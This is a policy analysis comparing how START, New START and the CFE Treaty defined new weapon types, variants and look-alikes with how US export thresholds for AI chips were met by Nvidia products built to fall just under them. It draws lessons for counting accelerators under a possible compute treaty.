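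START ruled this out by defining the length of a solid-fuel stage, for its new-type tests, as essentially the length of its motor, meaning the case filled with fuel. The length of a liquid-fuel stage was the combined length of its propellant tanks. This was sensible because the amount of fuel affects what the missile can do, while a different nozzle can change the overall length without adding fuel. A die-area test for accelerators would need a similar definition, because a package may hold compute dies, memory and connecting silicon, and the total area depends on which of them count.

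Launch weight was harder to check than length. If a state had claimed a new type because of its launch weight, the other side could have weighed the old and new missiles or determined their weights by some other agreed means. The negotiators left the procedure to the joint commission, which had to work it out before the state started to deploy the new missile.

#### Was the line drawn around Topol-M?

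Topol-M fell so close to START's limit that some people suspect the negotiators designed the tests to let it pass as a variant. The negotiators did have successors to the SS-25 in mind, since they wrote a special rule about them. But that rule made it harder to claim that such a successor was new, which suggests that the Americans were worried about a false claim of novelty. Topol-M's designers finished their work after the treaty was signed and may have kept the missile inside limits they already knew, which would also explain the figures.

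Topol-M's length and diameter each differed from Topol's by more than three percent, so Russia had to declare it as a variant. A variant did not get its own warhead count, so Topol-M inherited Topol's count of one.

### Russia's case for the RS-24

By 2007 that count had become a problem. Russia was deploying Topol-M slowly, and many Russian experts thought that putting several warheads on each missile would compensate. Article V of START barred a party from increasing the number of warheads attributed to a type and from flight-testing the type with more reentry vehicles than that number. Russia therefore could not load more warheads onto Topol-M or test it with a second reentry vehicle, so it needed a missile that counted as new from its first flight.

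Russia flight-tested the RS-24 on May 29, 2007. It reportedly carried between three and six warheads of the same kind as those on the Bulava, a new submarine missile. Outside analysts concluded that the front section was new but the rest was a Topol-M. If they were right, the RS-24 had the same stages, propellant, length and diameter as Topol-M, and about the same weight. In that case, Russia could not have used five of START's six criteria to classify the RS-24 as a new type, whichever of the two older missiles the parties compared it with, and the only remaining criterion was throw-weight combined with first-stage length.

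#### Two possible baselines

The RS-24 could qualify as a new type quite easily if compared with Topol. Its first stage would already be 6.8 percent shorter than Topol's, because Topol-M's was. Russia would only have had to raise the throw-weight to 1,210 kilograms, less than one percent more than Topol-M's.

Compared with Topol-M, the RS-24 could not qualify as a new type if the two missiles had identical first stages, because the test required a change in first-stage length as well as a higher throw-weight. To qualify, the RS-24 would have needed a first stage about 35 centimeters longer or shorter and a throw-weight of 1,452 kilograms.

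START's wording does not make clear which of these baselines applies. A new type had to differ from "an ICBM or SLBM, respectively, of each type declared previously" (an SLBM is a submarine-launched ballistic missile). Topol and Topol-M were both ICBMs of the same declared type. The agreed statement on the combined test also requires a comparison with one type and does not mention variants. It refers the parties to the throw-weight in the data exchange, but that settles the question only if a type has a single figure.

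The treaty's wording gave Russia a reasonable argument for comparing the RS-24 with Topol, the missile that originally defined the type, but a comparison with Topol-M better fits the purpose of the tests. The negotiators wanted each new type to be the product of substantial work, and an increase of ten kilograms over a missile already in service hardly qualifies. Most of the difference between Topol and the RS-24 came from work that Russia had already declared as a variant.

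Under SALT II, a fixed baseline had kept states from creeping past the limit in small steps. But under START, a state could use the same kind of baseline to build up differences gradually as variants, and then claim a new type after one trivial final step. Comparing each missile with the latest variant would prevent this, but it would again allow the creeping changes that SALT II had ruled out. The right baseline depends on whether the greater risk is that a state will claim a new type too easily or that it will pass off a changed missile as the old type. A chip treaty with attributed values would face both risks, because makers often improve a product in small steps and a state might want the improved chip counted under either a new entry or the old one.

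#### The prototype rule

Russia did not have to settle the throw-weight question immediately. START's prototype exemption covered a new type for up to 20 flights, as long as the type had no attributed warheads or throw-weight and no deployed launchers. The treaty barred prototypes from submarine bases and from the maintenance facilities of ICBM bases, so a state could not quietly mix them with its operational missiles.

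This rule is somewhat circular when a missile relies on the combined test. A missile can be a prototype only if it belongs to a new type. But whether it is new depends partly on its throw-weight, which the owner must demonstrate in flight tests conducted while the missile is a prototype. The other side therefore has to rely at first on the owner's claim about throw-weight.

The missile's owner had to provide some information before the twentieth flight. The missile's size and weight were due immediately, and certain throw-weight data were due in connection with the eighth flight, though under some conditions the owner could leave the first seven flights out of the throw-weight calculation. The prototype rule could therefore postpone the argument over whether the RS-24 was new only if Topol was the baseline. If Topol-M was the baseline, the dimensions alone would have shown that the RS-24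 was not new, and its first flight with several reentry vehicles would have been a violation.

START was due to expire on December 5, 2009, a little over thirty months after the RS-24's first flight. The SS-25 had flown only four or five times in its first thirteen months. At that pace the RS-24 would have made about ten flights by then, so Russia could wait for the treaty to expire.

#### What each side said

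Russia presented the RS-24 as a new missile with multiple warheads and treated it as a prototype. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the American government prepared for the Senate in 2010, confirms the prototype status. Under START's definition of a prototype, this meant that Russia had not yet attributed any warheads or throw-weight to the RS-24.

The American government apparently chose not to challenge this in 2007. It may have found the prototype explanation satisfactory, and it had no plans to extend START anyway. The 2010 analysis mentions that the RS-24 had been a prototype "under the provisions of the START Treaty" and raises no objection, but it does not find that Russia had complied. Its purpose was to explain New START to the senators who had to approve it, rather than to review Russia's record under START.

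The charge of a violation depended on outside analysts' assumptions that the RS-24 was physically a Topol-M and that the Topol-M was the right baseline. The first assumption was plausible from the start, but the second was a legal question that the two governments never answered in public. The evidence supports a suspicion that Russia exploited the definition, but it does not establish a breach.

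### New START's answer

Russia deployed the RS-24 after START had expired and before New START entered into force. New START's negotiators put it on the list of existing types in Article III, which also has separate entries for Topol (RS-12M) and Topol-M (RS-12M2). They did not try to decide retroactively whether it had been a new type. If the RS-24 had the dimensions of a Topol-M, it would have failed New START's own test for a new type, but existing types did not have to pass any test, so nobody had to measure the difference.

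The parties also removed the reason for the dispute by counting actual warheads. Russia could now put more warheads on an existing type of missile as long as it stayed within the overall limit of 1,550. Each side could choose the composition of its forces and introduce new types, so neither could get a more favorable warhead count or avoid a ban by misstating whether a missile was new.

#### A threshold of three percent

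Because new-type status no longer brought such advantages, the negotiators could make it easy to obtain. They kept the tests for stages and propellant and dropped those for launch weight and throw-weight. A missile also counted as a new type if its first-stage diameter, its first-stage length or its length without the front section differed by more than three percent from that of each type already declared.

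They chose three percent to match the margin that inspectors used to confirm declared dimensions. START had needed compulsory variants to cover missiles that fell between the two thresholds. New START had no such gap, because a missile too long or too wide to be confirmed as one type was also different enough in that dimension to be another.

Declaring variants then became optional. A party could declare a missile a variant if it did not differ enough to be a new type and the other side could tell it apart.

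The three percent margin also determined where inspectors could look. They could check a container or covered object if it was large enough to hold a missile, meaning that each of its dimensions was at least 97 percent of an agreed minimum. The parties based these minimums on the smallest missiles or missile parts that inspectors could expect to find at each kind of site, and could revise them if a new type appeared.

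Matching the threshold to the measurements makes a definition easy to apply, but the definition can then miss important changes in performance. Under New START, a state could improve a missile's engines and increase its throw-weight by a third without creating a new type, as long as the casing stayed the same. This did little harm because the parties counted the actual warheads. But an accelerator treaty that gave each type a fixed performance value would not count the extra performance of a much faster chip in a package of the same size. The threshold would also have to be larger than the normal variation between units of one product, or inspectors would mistake that variation for new types.

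#### Versions and distinguishing features

Both treaties also used the term "version" for equipment belonging to a missile type. In START, it applied to mobile launchers, the fixed structures that sheltered them, and support equipment, and versions were distinguished by external differences. In New START, it applied only to mobile launchers, and the differences could be external or functional. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions* explains why the START negotiators didn't call these variants. One reason is that "variant" suggests a basic model from which others are derived, while "version" suggests several models of equal standing. This distinction could matter for accelerators because a maker may sell a module and a plug-in card with the same die, and neither is obviously the original.

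The treaties also required a variant to be distinguishable. The owner chose the distinguishing features, but they had to include a functional difference, so paint alone was not enough. If the functional difference was internal, the owner also had to provide an external difference that inspectors could see. In July 1991, after Soviet negotiators complained that the American features for bombers would be inadequate, the Americans accepted that the features had to be "meaningful". A party dissatisfied with the other side's features could take the matter to the joint commission.

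If this applied to accelerators, a maker who put a different die under the same cooler and wanted it treated as a separate variant would have to mark the outside too. Inspectors would then not have to open every machine, but they would need some way to check that the mark matched the die.

#### Exhibitions

New START's negotiators partly solved that problem for Russia's land-based missiles, which are also hard to see because their crews store, move and launch them in canisters. Inspectors had to see what belonged inside a canister before they could rely on it.

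The owner held an exhibition of each new type, variant or version. It notified the other side of the data and invited it to send a team. The owner's escorts then gave the team the technical data, and photographs and drawings of any distinguishing features. For a missile kept in a canister, the owner had to show a first stage, an assembled missile and the canister. The team could measure each item and take away three photographs of it. The two sides recorded the measurements in a signed report. At later inspections, the escorts had to designate the same points for measurement as at the exhibition, so that a different choice of end points could not change the measured length.

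The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* notes that the drafters worded the exhibition rule specifically to cover the RS-24. Otherwise, Russia might have argued that the RS-24 needed no exhibition because it was an existing type, even though no American inspector had seen one under START. Russia had to exhibit the missile by the date inspections could begin, 60 days after the treaty entered into force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*, the treaty entered into force on February 5, 2011, so the deadline fell in early April. The exhibition gave the Americans dimensions to use in later inspections and let them see how closely the missile resembled a Topol-M.

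Exhibitions had no annual limit and took place at the owner's invitation, at a time and place the owner chose. They were therefore good for establishing what a declared item looked like, but not for finding undeclared ones.

#### Unique identifiers

New START also required a unique identifier on every ICBM, submarine-launched missile and heavy bomber, including prototypes. The identifier combined letters and numbers, and the owner could not use it twice or change it after reporting it. Each side used its own marking technology. The identifier went on the first stage of a missile, and also on the canister if the canister hid the stage. For a missile in a silo, the owner also had to display the identifier on or near the launcher. The United States planned to use its bombers' existing tail numbers.

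The identifiers let the parties track individual missiles through the records. If a missile with a known number reappeared under another type, the other side could ask why. Inspectors still needed their measurements, because the owner had applied the number and it was not proof that the original declaration was correct. But a state that wanted to relabel a missile had to make the new declaration consistent with every earlier report about the same number. Accelerators are better suited to this kind of tracking than missiles, since a maker can store a number inside the chip as well as print it on the outside, although the maker would control both.

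New START recorded prototypes more fully than START had. The limit of 20 launches remained, but each prototype now counted as a non-deployed missile and had to be recorded individually. The treaty set no central limit on non-deployed missiles, so a state could still test and cancel a design freely.

#### New types and new kinds

The definitions covered modified ICBMs, submarine missiles and bombers, but a state could also build a long-range weapon that was none of these. New START called this a "new kind" of strategic offensive arm. If one side thought the other was developing one, it could raise the question in the treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission. The developing side had to try to resolve the dispute there but could deploy the weapon in the meantime.

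The parties had a numerical test for a changed missile, but they could only discuss something that fell outside the existing categories. A chip treaty would probably need both a numerical test and a way to discuss exceptions. A percentage rule can compare two accelerators that work similarly, but it is of little use for a product the drafters didn't foresee.

### The RS-26 and the end of the treaty

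A later Russian missile, the RS-26, led to a dispute about range. Both START and New START defined an ICBM as a land-based ballistic missile with a range above 5,500 kilometers, and the 1987 INF Treaty banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Russia treated the RS-26 as an ICBM. Critics alleged that it was a medium-range weapon, because Russia reportedly flew it a little over 5,500 kilometers once and then tested it over much shorter distances.

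The definition favored Russia because it treated range as the greatest distance for a missile of that type, which one long flight was enough to show. The critics could reasonably object that a missile may fly that far with a light load and still be intended for nearer targets with a heavier one. But when the United States formally accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty, the accusation concerned a cruise missile, not the RS-26.

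The United States and Russia extended New START for five years in February 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, according to the encyclopedia entry *New START*. The duties to declare new types, exhibit them and number each missile ended with the treaty.

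## The Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty and its list of named models

The missile treaties dealt with changed products by measuring them, but a treaty can also name the products it covers. NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, did this in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, or CFE Treaty, which their 22 members signed in Paris in November 1990. Each alliance could keep 20,000 battle tanks, 30,000 armored combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, 1993).

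### Categories, types and versions

The treaty first defines each category in general terms. A battle tank, for example, is a tracked armored fighting vehicle that weighs at least 16.5 metric tons unladen and has a gun of at least 75 millimeters that can rotate 360 degrees. The treaty's Protocol on Existing Types then names the equipment that met the definitions in 1990. Its tank list has 21 names, from the Soviet T-34 of the Second World War to the American M-1.

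Each name stands for a type, which includes every model and version of the listed tank. An American government analysis of the protocol, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article XXII*, calls this the "type rule". The negotiators wrote only "M-60", which also covered the M-60A1, the M-60A1 Rise/Passive and the M-60A3. These versions differ slightly but look similar from outside. Without the rule, the negotiators would have needed a much longer list, and the owner of an omitted version could have argued that it didn't count.

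The protocol has no test for when a modified tank counts as a new type rather than a version of an existing one. The negotiators mostly followed the names that armies already used. They listed the T-54 and the T-55 separately, for instance, but gave the Mi-8 and Mi-17 helicopters a single entry.

The parties could leave the definition of a new type vague because every tank counted as one tank. A T-34 used up as much of the allowance as an M-1, so a state gained nothing by presenting an improved M-60 as a new type, or by denying that it was one. The same would hold for an accelerator treaty that only counted chips. But if the treaty gave each type a performance value, a type rule this vague would not settle whether an H200 is a version of the H100, and the parties would again be arguing over whether it counts as 1 or 1.9.

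The CFE Treaty's limits applied to a vehicle if it belonged to a limited category, and the definitions made these limits hard to avoid for tanks. A tank lightened to 16 tons would become a "heavy armament combat vehicle", a class that starts at six tons and had a limit of only 1,500 per alliance. Removing fuel, ammunition or removable reactive armor would not help, because unladen weight already excludes them. The treaty therefore used numerical thresholds to separate categories, while the missile treaties used them to separate types.

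### Data and photographs

The parties exchanged photographs of their equipment and limited technical data on it in Vienna the day before they signed the treaty. For a tank, a state gave the type, its national name for the vehicle, the caliber of the main gun and the unladen weight. For a combat aircraft, it gave only the type and the national name.

Requiring both names made renaming less useful, because an army could call a vehicle anything but still had to state which agreed type it belonged to. Some entries in the protocol also group several names together, such as "OH-58 Kiowa/AB-206/CH-136" for closely related helicopters. The type stayed the same when the owner changed. The Soviet T-72 is listed among the Western tanks as well as the Eastern ones because Germany acquired East German equipment when it reunified.

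The photographs showed each type from the side, the front and above, next to a gauge marked in half-meter sections. The owner chose one version of each type as the "exemplar" and had to photograph other versions only if they looked significantly different from outside. An inspector could use these pictures to recognize a tank without measuring it to within a few percent.

Exterior photographs were not enough to distinguish armored vehicles that looked the same outside but differed inside, and they would help less with accelerators.

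### Look-alikes and the MT-LB

Armies often use the hull of an armored personnel carrier for other purposes, such as command posts. The treaty calls such a vehicle a look-alike if it has the same chassis as a carrier that the treaty limits and resembles it externally, but has no gun of 20 millimeters or more and cannot transport an infantry squad. A look-alike could still be armed, and the list includes a version of the American M113 with the MILAN anti-tank missile. Look-alikes did not count toward the limits, but states had to report them.

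Every version of a listed personnel carrier counted unless the protocol named it as a look-alike. The BTR-40, a Soviet carrier, had one exempt version, the BTR-40 CP. Any other BTR-40 counted, even if it could not serve as a personnel carrier. A state that wanted to exempt a version therefore had to get the other parties to agree to name it. This led to a long list of exceptions, with about eighteen for the MT-LB alone.

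Because the difference was inside, the owner also had to supply a photograph of the interior feature that made the vehicle a look-alike. An inspector who saw inside a vehicle could compare it with the photograph. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Inspection*, the sites open to inspection included the places where look-alikes were routinely present.

The MT-LB was the hardest case. It is a lightly armored, multipurpose vehicle that several East European armies used as a personnel carrier. The Soviet army also used it this way in the far north, where the vehicle coped well with snow and ice, but used most of its MT-LBs as tractors for anti-tank guns. Soviet negotiators insisted that the treaty should not cover the vehicle. This was hard to accept because the tractors had enough seats to carry a squad.

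The Western states eventually accepted a Soviet proposal to alter the tractors. The owner had to remove the squad's seats on the left side and weld ammunition racks to the side and floor at six or more points. The vehicle then became an MT-LB-AT, a listed look-alike. Any MT-LB without an approved modification counted as a personnel carrier.

The Soviet Union reported that only 1,300 of its 10,200 MT-LBs were unmodified when it signed the treaty. The other 8,900, equal to almost 30 percent of the Warsaw Pact's allowance of armored combat vehicles, were exempt. According to the American analysis, the alteration was as effective as those on many Western look-alikes. But it was probably easier to undo than destroying a vehicle, because a workshop could cut the welds and put the seats back. A die with some blocks fused off would also be a kind of look-alike, though much harder to restore than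 an MT-LB.

#### When the name was not enough

Some helicopters, including the Mi-8, could be attack or support helicopters, depending on their equipment. The negotiators put these types on both lists and let the owner classify each model or version by its weapons capability. If the owner classified one as a support helicopter, inspectors could look inside it. An accelerator treaty might need a similar rule for a die that a maker sells under one name with different parts enabled.

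The negotiators also capped some exemptions. The Soviet Union could exclude no more than 100 Mi-24 helicopters equipped for reconnaissance and similar tasks. A state could remove no more than 550 combat-capable training aircraft from the count by certifying that they were unarmed. The negotiators set no such cap on look-alikes or armored ambulances.

### Disputes over what counted

The treaty exempted ambulances because the Geneva Convention gives them a special status. An armored ambulance counted as neither a combat vehicle nor a look-alike, so its owner did not have to have it listed or photograph its interior.

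In June 1998 the American government told Congress that Russia had used this exemption improperly. According to Boese's *CFE Compliance Report Issued; Treaty Adaptation Talks Continue*, Russia had left more than 180 armored combat vehicles out of its July 1997 declaration by marking them as ambulances. Russia did not need the exemption to meet its overall limits at the time. The vehicles may have mattered more on the treaty's flanks, the border regions where Russia had lower limits, because its July declarations in later years covered those regions.

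The parties never settled the matter. The U.S. Department of State's *Compliance with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2011) still listed the ambulances as a compliance issue. The department also accused Russia of reporting some infantry fighting vehicles as look-alikes and later not reporting them at all. Armenia, it said, had apparently failed to declare all its look-alikes based on the MT-LBu, a related vehicle. The department did not consider any of these problems militarily significant for the United States or NATO. By then, discussion had shifted from these problems to Russia's decision to stop implementing the treaty in 2007.

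An earlier and larger dispute was about who held the equipment, not how to classify it. The Soviet Union maintained that the treaty did not cover its naval infantry and coastal defense forces, which had 933 tanks, 1,725 armored combat vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. All the other signatories disagreed.

In June 1991 the Soviet Union promised to make additional cuts equal to those holdings. *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (Federation of American Scientists) included a pledge to convert 753 MT-LBs into MT-LB-AT look-alikes instead of destroying them. A British minister told Parliament that the signatories had found this a satisfactory basis for ratification (Hansard, 1991). The two sides kept their different legal views, and in 2011 the United States said that Ukraine, which had inherited part of the obligation, still had not completed its share.

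States could also take equipment out of the count by declaring that it was awaiting export. Boese reports that Ukraine had no such items in 1992 and more than 700 in 1997. Belarus put almost 300 tanks in this category in 1996, then exchanged almost 150 of them for tanks in active units, which made it doubtful that they were meant for export. The treaty also exempted equipment used only for research and development, and set no fixed cap on it. If a state reported an unusually high number in more than two annual exchanges in a row, the others could ask it to explain, which would be too weak a safeguard for prototype accelerators.

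### Keeping the list current

The 1990 list would soon have been out of date, so the protocol required a state to notify the others when a new type, or a new version of a listed type, entered service with its armed forces in the treaty area. The notification had to include the data and photographs. Within 60 days the parties had to start updating the list in the Joint Consultative Group, the body that dealt with compliance and disputes. Updates did not count as amendments, so national parliaments did not have to ratify them.

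The F-117, an American stealth aircraft missing from the 1990 list, was an early test of how the treaty handled new types. When the United States sent it to the Paris air show in 1991, it stayed in the treaty area for more than seven days, so the United States notified the other parties of a new type. In answers to the Senate, published by the Federation of American Scientists, American officials explained that later visits would require only the normal annual reporting. If the aircraft had stayed in America, the United States would not have had to notify anyone. Copying this geographical rule would leave a large gap in an accelerator treaty, because a chip can serve users on another continent.

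The 60-day deadline applied only to the start of the update. The Joint Consultative Group worked by consensus, so a single party could block a change to the list. Blocking a change did not exempt a new tank from the limits, however, because they applied to all equipment that met the general definitions. Britain, for example, declared the Mastiff as an armored combat vehicle, although it is not on the 1990 list. The UK government's *Vehicle & Aircraft Holdings within the scope of the Conventional Armed Forces* (2017) shows the number of Mastiffs declared rising from 72 to 222 in a year.

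The definitions also protected the treaty against renamed products. An old tank would still have counted as a tank if a state had given it a new name. A new command vehicle based on a listed carrier would have counted until every party agreed to add it to the look-alikes, so delay would have hurt the state that wanted the exemption. A bare list of names, such as the list of Huawei chips in American export guidance, lacks this protection unless a general rule also covers products that nobody has named yet.

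But the parties could use the update procedure only for equipment that fit an existing category. Limiting a weapon outside those categories would have required an amendment, which every party had to approve and ratify. In *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, Graef writes that political differences made it impossible to adapt the treaty to new technology. He thinks any successor will have to address long-range precision weapons and uncrewed systems, which have become more important in war.

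### The treaty after Russia's withdrawal

Russia gave notice in June 2023 that it would withdraw from the treaty, and the withdrawal took effect on November 7. Its stated reasons included the enlargement of NATO, the failure of NATO states to ratify a revised version of the treaty, and transfers of conventional arms. None of these reasons concerned the list of types, so the treaty's collapse is not evidence against named lists.

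NATO announced on the same day that its members would suspend the treaty for as long as necessary. According to Graef, 19 of the 29 remaining parties had given official notice of suspension by the end of 2023. AFP's *Belarus halts participation in European military treaty* (2024) reported that Belarus followed in May 2024. Most of the remaining parties have suspended the treaty without withdrawing from it, so it still formally exists but no longer limits the forces of Russia or NATO.

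## Export-control thresholds and the chips built to fit under them

American export rules for AI chips rely mainly on numerical thresholds, such as limits on computing speed, whereas the CFE Treaty listed most of its equipment by name. The rules have had the longest practical test of any numerical definition of an AI chip. Since October 2022, Nvidia has repeatedly designed accelerators that fall just under the thresholds, and American officials have repeatedly changed the rules in response.

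The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sets the export rules and can change a threshold without asking China, sometimes with effect from the day of publication. Under a treaty, the party that benefits from a gap would usually have to agree to close it, so a gap that lasted a year under the export rules could last much longer.

Nvidia also had different incentives from a state that wants to cheat. It wanted to sell its chips, so it published their specifications and said publicly that they were legal. The export rules are therefore good evidence of how a lawful designer responds to a numerical limit, but poor evidence about concealment. They also mostly determine whether a chip needs a license, whereas a treaty would have to sort the covered chips into types and count them.

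### Two tests in October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a license to send a chip to China if the chip met two thresholds. Its connections to other chips had to carry a combined 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions, and its computing rate in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processed, had to be at least 4,800.

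The formula multiplies by bit length because a chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. A chip reached 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

Both thresholds closely match the A100, Nvidia's main data-center accelerator before the H100. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and multiplying those two numbers gives 4,992. Its links to other accelerators carry exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The match was deliberate, as Nvidia had disclosed in August 2022 that the government was requiring licenses for the A100, the H100 and any future chip that roughly equaled the A100 in both computing performance and link speed.

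The bureau anticipated some ways around the tests. It covered chips that were "programmable to have" the forbidden transfer rate, so a software limit that the buyer could remove would not have exempted a chip. It also told exporters to use the highest speed that the maker claimed in a manual or brochure. That works for a company that wants to impress customers, but a government that builds chips for its own use could understate their speed in its documents.

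The transfer test left out traffic between the chip and its working memory. As a result, neither test measured memory speed.

### The A800 and the H800

A chip needed a license only if it met both tests, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement with a chip that met only one. To make the A800, it kept the A100's computing rate and cut the speed of the links from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The connection to the host computer added another 64, for a total of 464 gigabytes per second, well below the threshold of 600.

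In 2023 Nvidia also made a version of the H100 with slower links, the H800. It uses the same die, but its links ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. Including the host connection, the H800's total was 528 gigabytes per second. Its computing rate multiplied by bit length was still about 15,800, more than three times the threshold for that measure.

In November 2022 Nvidia said that the A800 met the government's test and could not be programmed to exceed the limit. The company was right under the text of the rule. It also said that the A800 had gone into production in the third quarter, before the bureau published the rule. Nvidia already knew roughly where the limits would be from the August notice.

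Slower links matter most when many accelerators train one model together and must exchange intermediate results. They have little effect on a model that fits on one accelerator, and engineers can reduce the traffic even in large training runs. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers avoided the method of splitting a model across chips that creates the most traffic, and they reserved 20 of each chip's 132 computing blocks, about 15 percent, for communication. Some of this work would have been necessary on H100s too.

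If a treaty had copied the 2022 definition, a state could have owned any number of H800s without counting one of them.

### Total processing performance and performance density

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the test for links between chips. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, explains that the change was meant to counter workarounds in which buyers matched one restricted chip with a larger number of smaller ones. To the same end, the bureau added a limit on computing power per unit of die area. Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule* notes that exceeding either the performance or the density threshold was now enough to restrict a chip. A designer could therefore no longer avoid the restrictions by lowering only one of the two figures.

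The Bureau of Industry and Security also rewrote its measure of computing rate. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) responds to companies that had complained about the old measure. One pointed out that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation". Another thought the term might cover any kind of data processing, including a network router's. The bureau replied that it had never meant to cover telecommunications equipment, but it admitted that the calculation was ambiguous. It considered writing a practical guide but decided that a simpler test would be better.

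The new measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

**TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length**

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Makers normally count this as two operations, which is why the formula contains a 2. TPP is therefore the maker's advertised rate, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length. If a chip handles several number formats, the exporter uses the one that gives the highest TPP. Speedups from skipping zeros, which can double an advertised rate, do not count.

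The second measure is performance density:

**Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area (in square millimeters)**

The bureau used the two measures together to define a strict category for the most powerful data-center chips and a lighter one for less powerful chips that were still useful for training large models.

| TPP | Performance density | Category for a data-center chip |
|---|---|---|
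| 4,800 or more | any | strict |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | strict |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | lighter |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | lighter |

For chips in the lighter category, the bureau created an exception that let exporters notify it of a planned sale to China and wait for an answer instead of applying for a license. This helped officials learn about products close to the limit. A treaty could require similar notice for chips near its own limit, so that its parties learn about new designs before many are built.

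Sellers could not avoid the thresholds by building a chip into a larger product. One company asked the bureau to exempt computers that contained a single restricted chip. The bureau refused, because exporters could then have evaded the rule by shipping the chip inside a computer.

#### The H20

Nvidia's next data-center accelerator for China was the H20, which again used the H100's die but with much less of its computing hardware enabled. It performs about 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and the die measures about 814 square millimeters:

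- TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368
- Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.91

The H20's TPP was 1.3 percent below the threshold of 2,400. Its density was 9 percent below the threshold of 3.2 that applied to chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400. At 150 trillion operations per second, the H20 would have reached a TPP of 2,400. The density threshold would then have been 1.6, and the chip would have been placed in the lighter category of export controls.

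Nvidia cut the H20's computing rate to 15 percent of the H100's. But it kept the full 900 gigabytes per second for links between accelerators and raised memory bandwidth to about 4,000 gigabytes per second, from 3,350 on the original H100.

The H20 suited buyers who wanted to run finished models. An accelerator has to read much of the model from memory to generate each new piece of text, so its speed is often limited by memory rather than arithmetic. Running models also became more important as developers released models that write long chains of reasoning before answering. For training, which needs far more arithmetic, the H20 was a poor substitute for an H100.

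The H20 raises the same problem as the H200, in a more extreme form. A state with 100,000 H20s would declare about 15,000 H100-equivalents if the treaty counted chips by TPP, and about 119,000 if it counted them by memory speed.

#### Gaming cards

The RTX 4090 is a graphics card for computer games, but it can also run AI models. The 2023 rule exempted chips that were neither designed nor marketed for data centers if their TPP was below 4,800. The RTX 4090 had a TPP of about 5,285, so it was not exempt. In December 2023 Nvidia introduced the RTX 4090D for China, with about 11 percent fewer computing cores and a TPP of about 4,708. According to Nvidia, the new card was about five percent slower in games than the RTX 4090.

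The exemption depended heavily on how the chip was marketed. The 4090D's die measures about 609 square millimeters, which gives it a performance density of about 7.7. At that density, the chip would have been in the strict category if Nvidia had sold it for data centers. The CFE Treaty also exempted vehicles based on their use, but the owner of an MT-LB had to alter the vehicle to qualify, by removing seats and welding in racks.

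The RTX 5090D followed in January 2025. Nvidia left all the cores of the standard RTX 5090 enabled and slowed only the AI arithmetic, which cut the TPP from about 6,700 to about 4,750.

The margins below come from Nvidia's published specifications.

| Product | Figure tested | Threshold | Margin | Left unchanged or improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 464 GB/s to other chips | 600 GB/s | 23% | computing rate |
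| H800 | 528 GB/s to other chips | 600 GB/s | 12% | computing rate |
| H20 | TPP of 2,368 | 2,400 | 1.3% | memory speed, links |
| H20 | density of 2.91 | 3.2 | 9% | memory speed, links |
| RTX 4090D | TPP of 4,708 | 4,800 | 1.9% | memory |
| RTX 5090D | TPP of 4,750 | 4,800 | 1.0% | memory, number of cores |

In December 2023 Jensen Huang said publicly that Nvidia was working closely with the government to create products that complied with the rules. A few days earlier the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had warned that if a company redesigned a chip around an export-control threshold to enable AI in China, she would control it "the very next day", but the government let Nvidia sell the H20 for another sixteen months.

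Raimondo's complaint resembles the American one about the SS-25, that the other side had followed the wording of the rules while defeating their purpose. Her complaint is weaker because her own department had chosen the thresholds. Once a threshold is published, designers know what they may build, and a competitive company will build it.

### Why dividing by die area invites larger dies

Performance density falls if the same computing power is spread over more silicon. If Nvidia had designed a compact 600-square-millimeter die for the H20, with only the hardware it needed, the density would have been 3.95, and the chip would have needed a license or at least a notification. With a TPP of 2,368, any die of 740 square millimeters or less would have been too small to avoid these requirements. The H20 avoided them because it used the H100's larger die, and the disabled parts still counted as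 area.

The bureau limited in two ways how makers could use a larger die area to avoid the strict category. It counted only the area of dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that foundries use in advanced chips, so a maker cannot lower the performance density by adding cheap silicon from an older process to the package. And a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is in the strict category regardless of its size.

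A data-center chip with a TPP of 2,400 can still stay outside both categories if it has more than 1,500 square millimeters of advanced silicon, and a chip with a TPP just under 4,800 can do so with about 3,000. Standard lithography machines can print at most about 858 square millimeters in one exposure, so a designer would have to combine several dies. This is expensive, since fewer large dies fit on a wafer and each is more likely to have a defect. The expense might deter a company but not a government that badly wanted the computing power.

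Density makes sense for export control because it makes replacing one restricted chip with many permitted ones more expensive. It is less useful for treaty accounting because two accelerators with the same TPP and memory can do about the same work, even if one has twice as much silicon.

### The H20 and an unpublished limit

The bureau began restricting memory in December 2024 with controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked kind that sits next to the die in an accelerator's package. These controls applied to memory sold separately, not to memory already packaged with a processor, so they did not restrict the H20.

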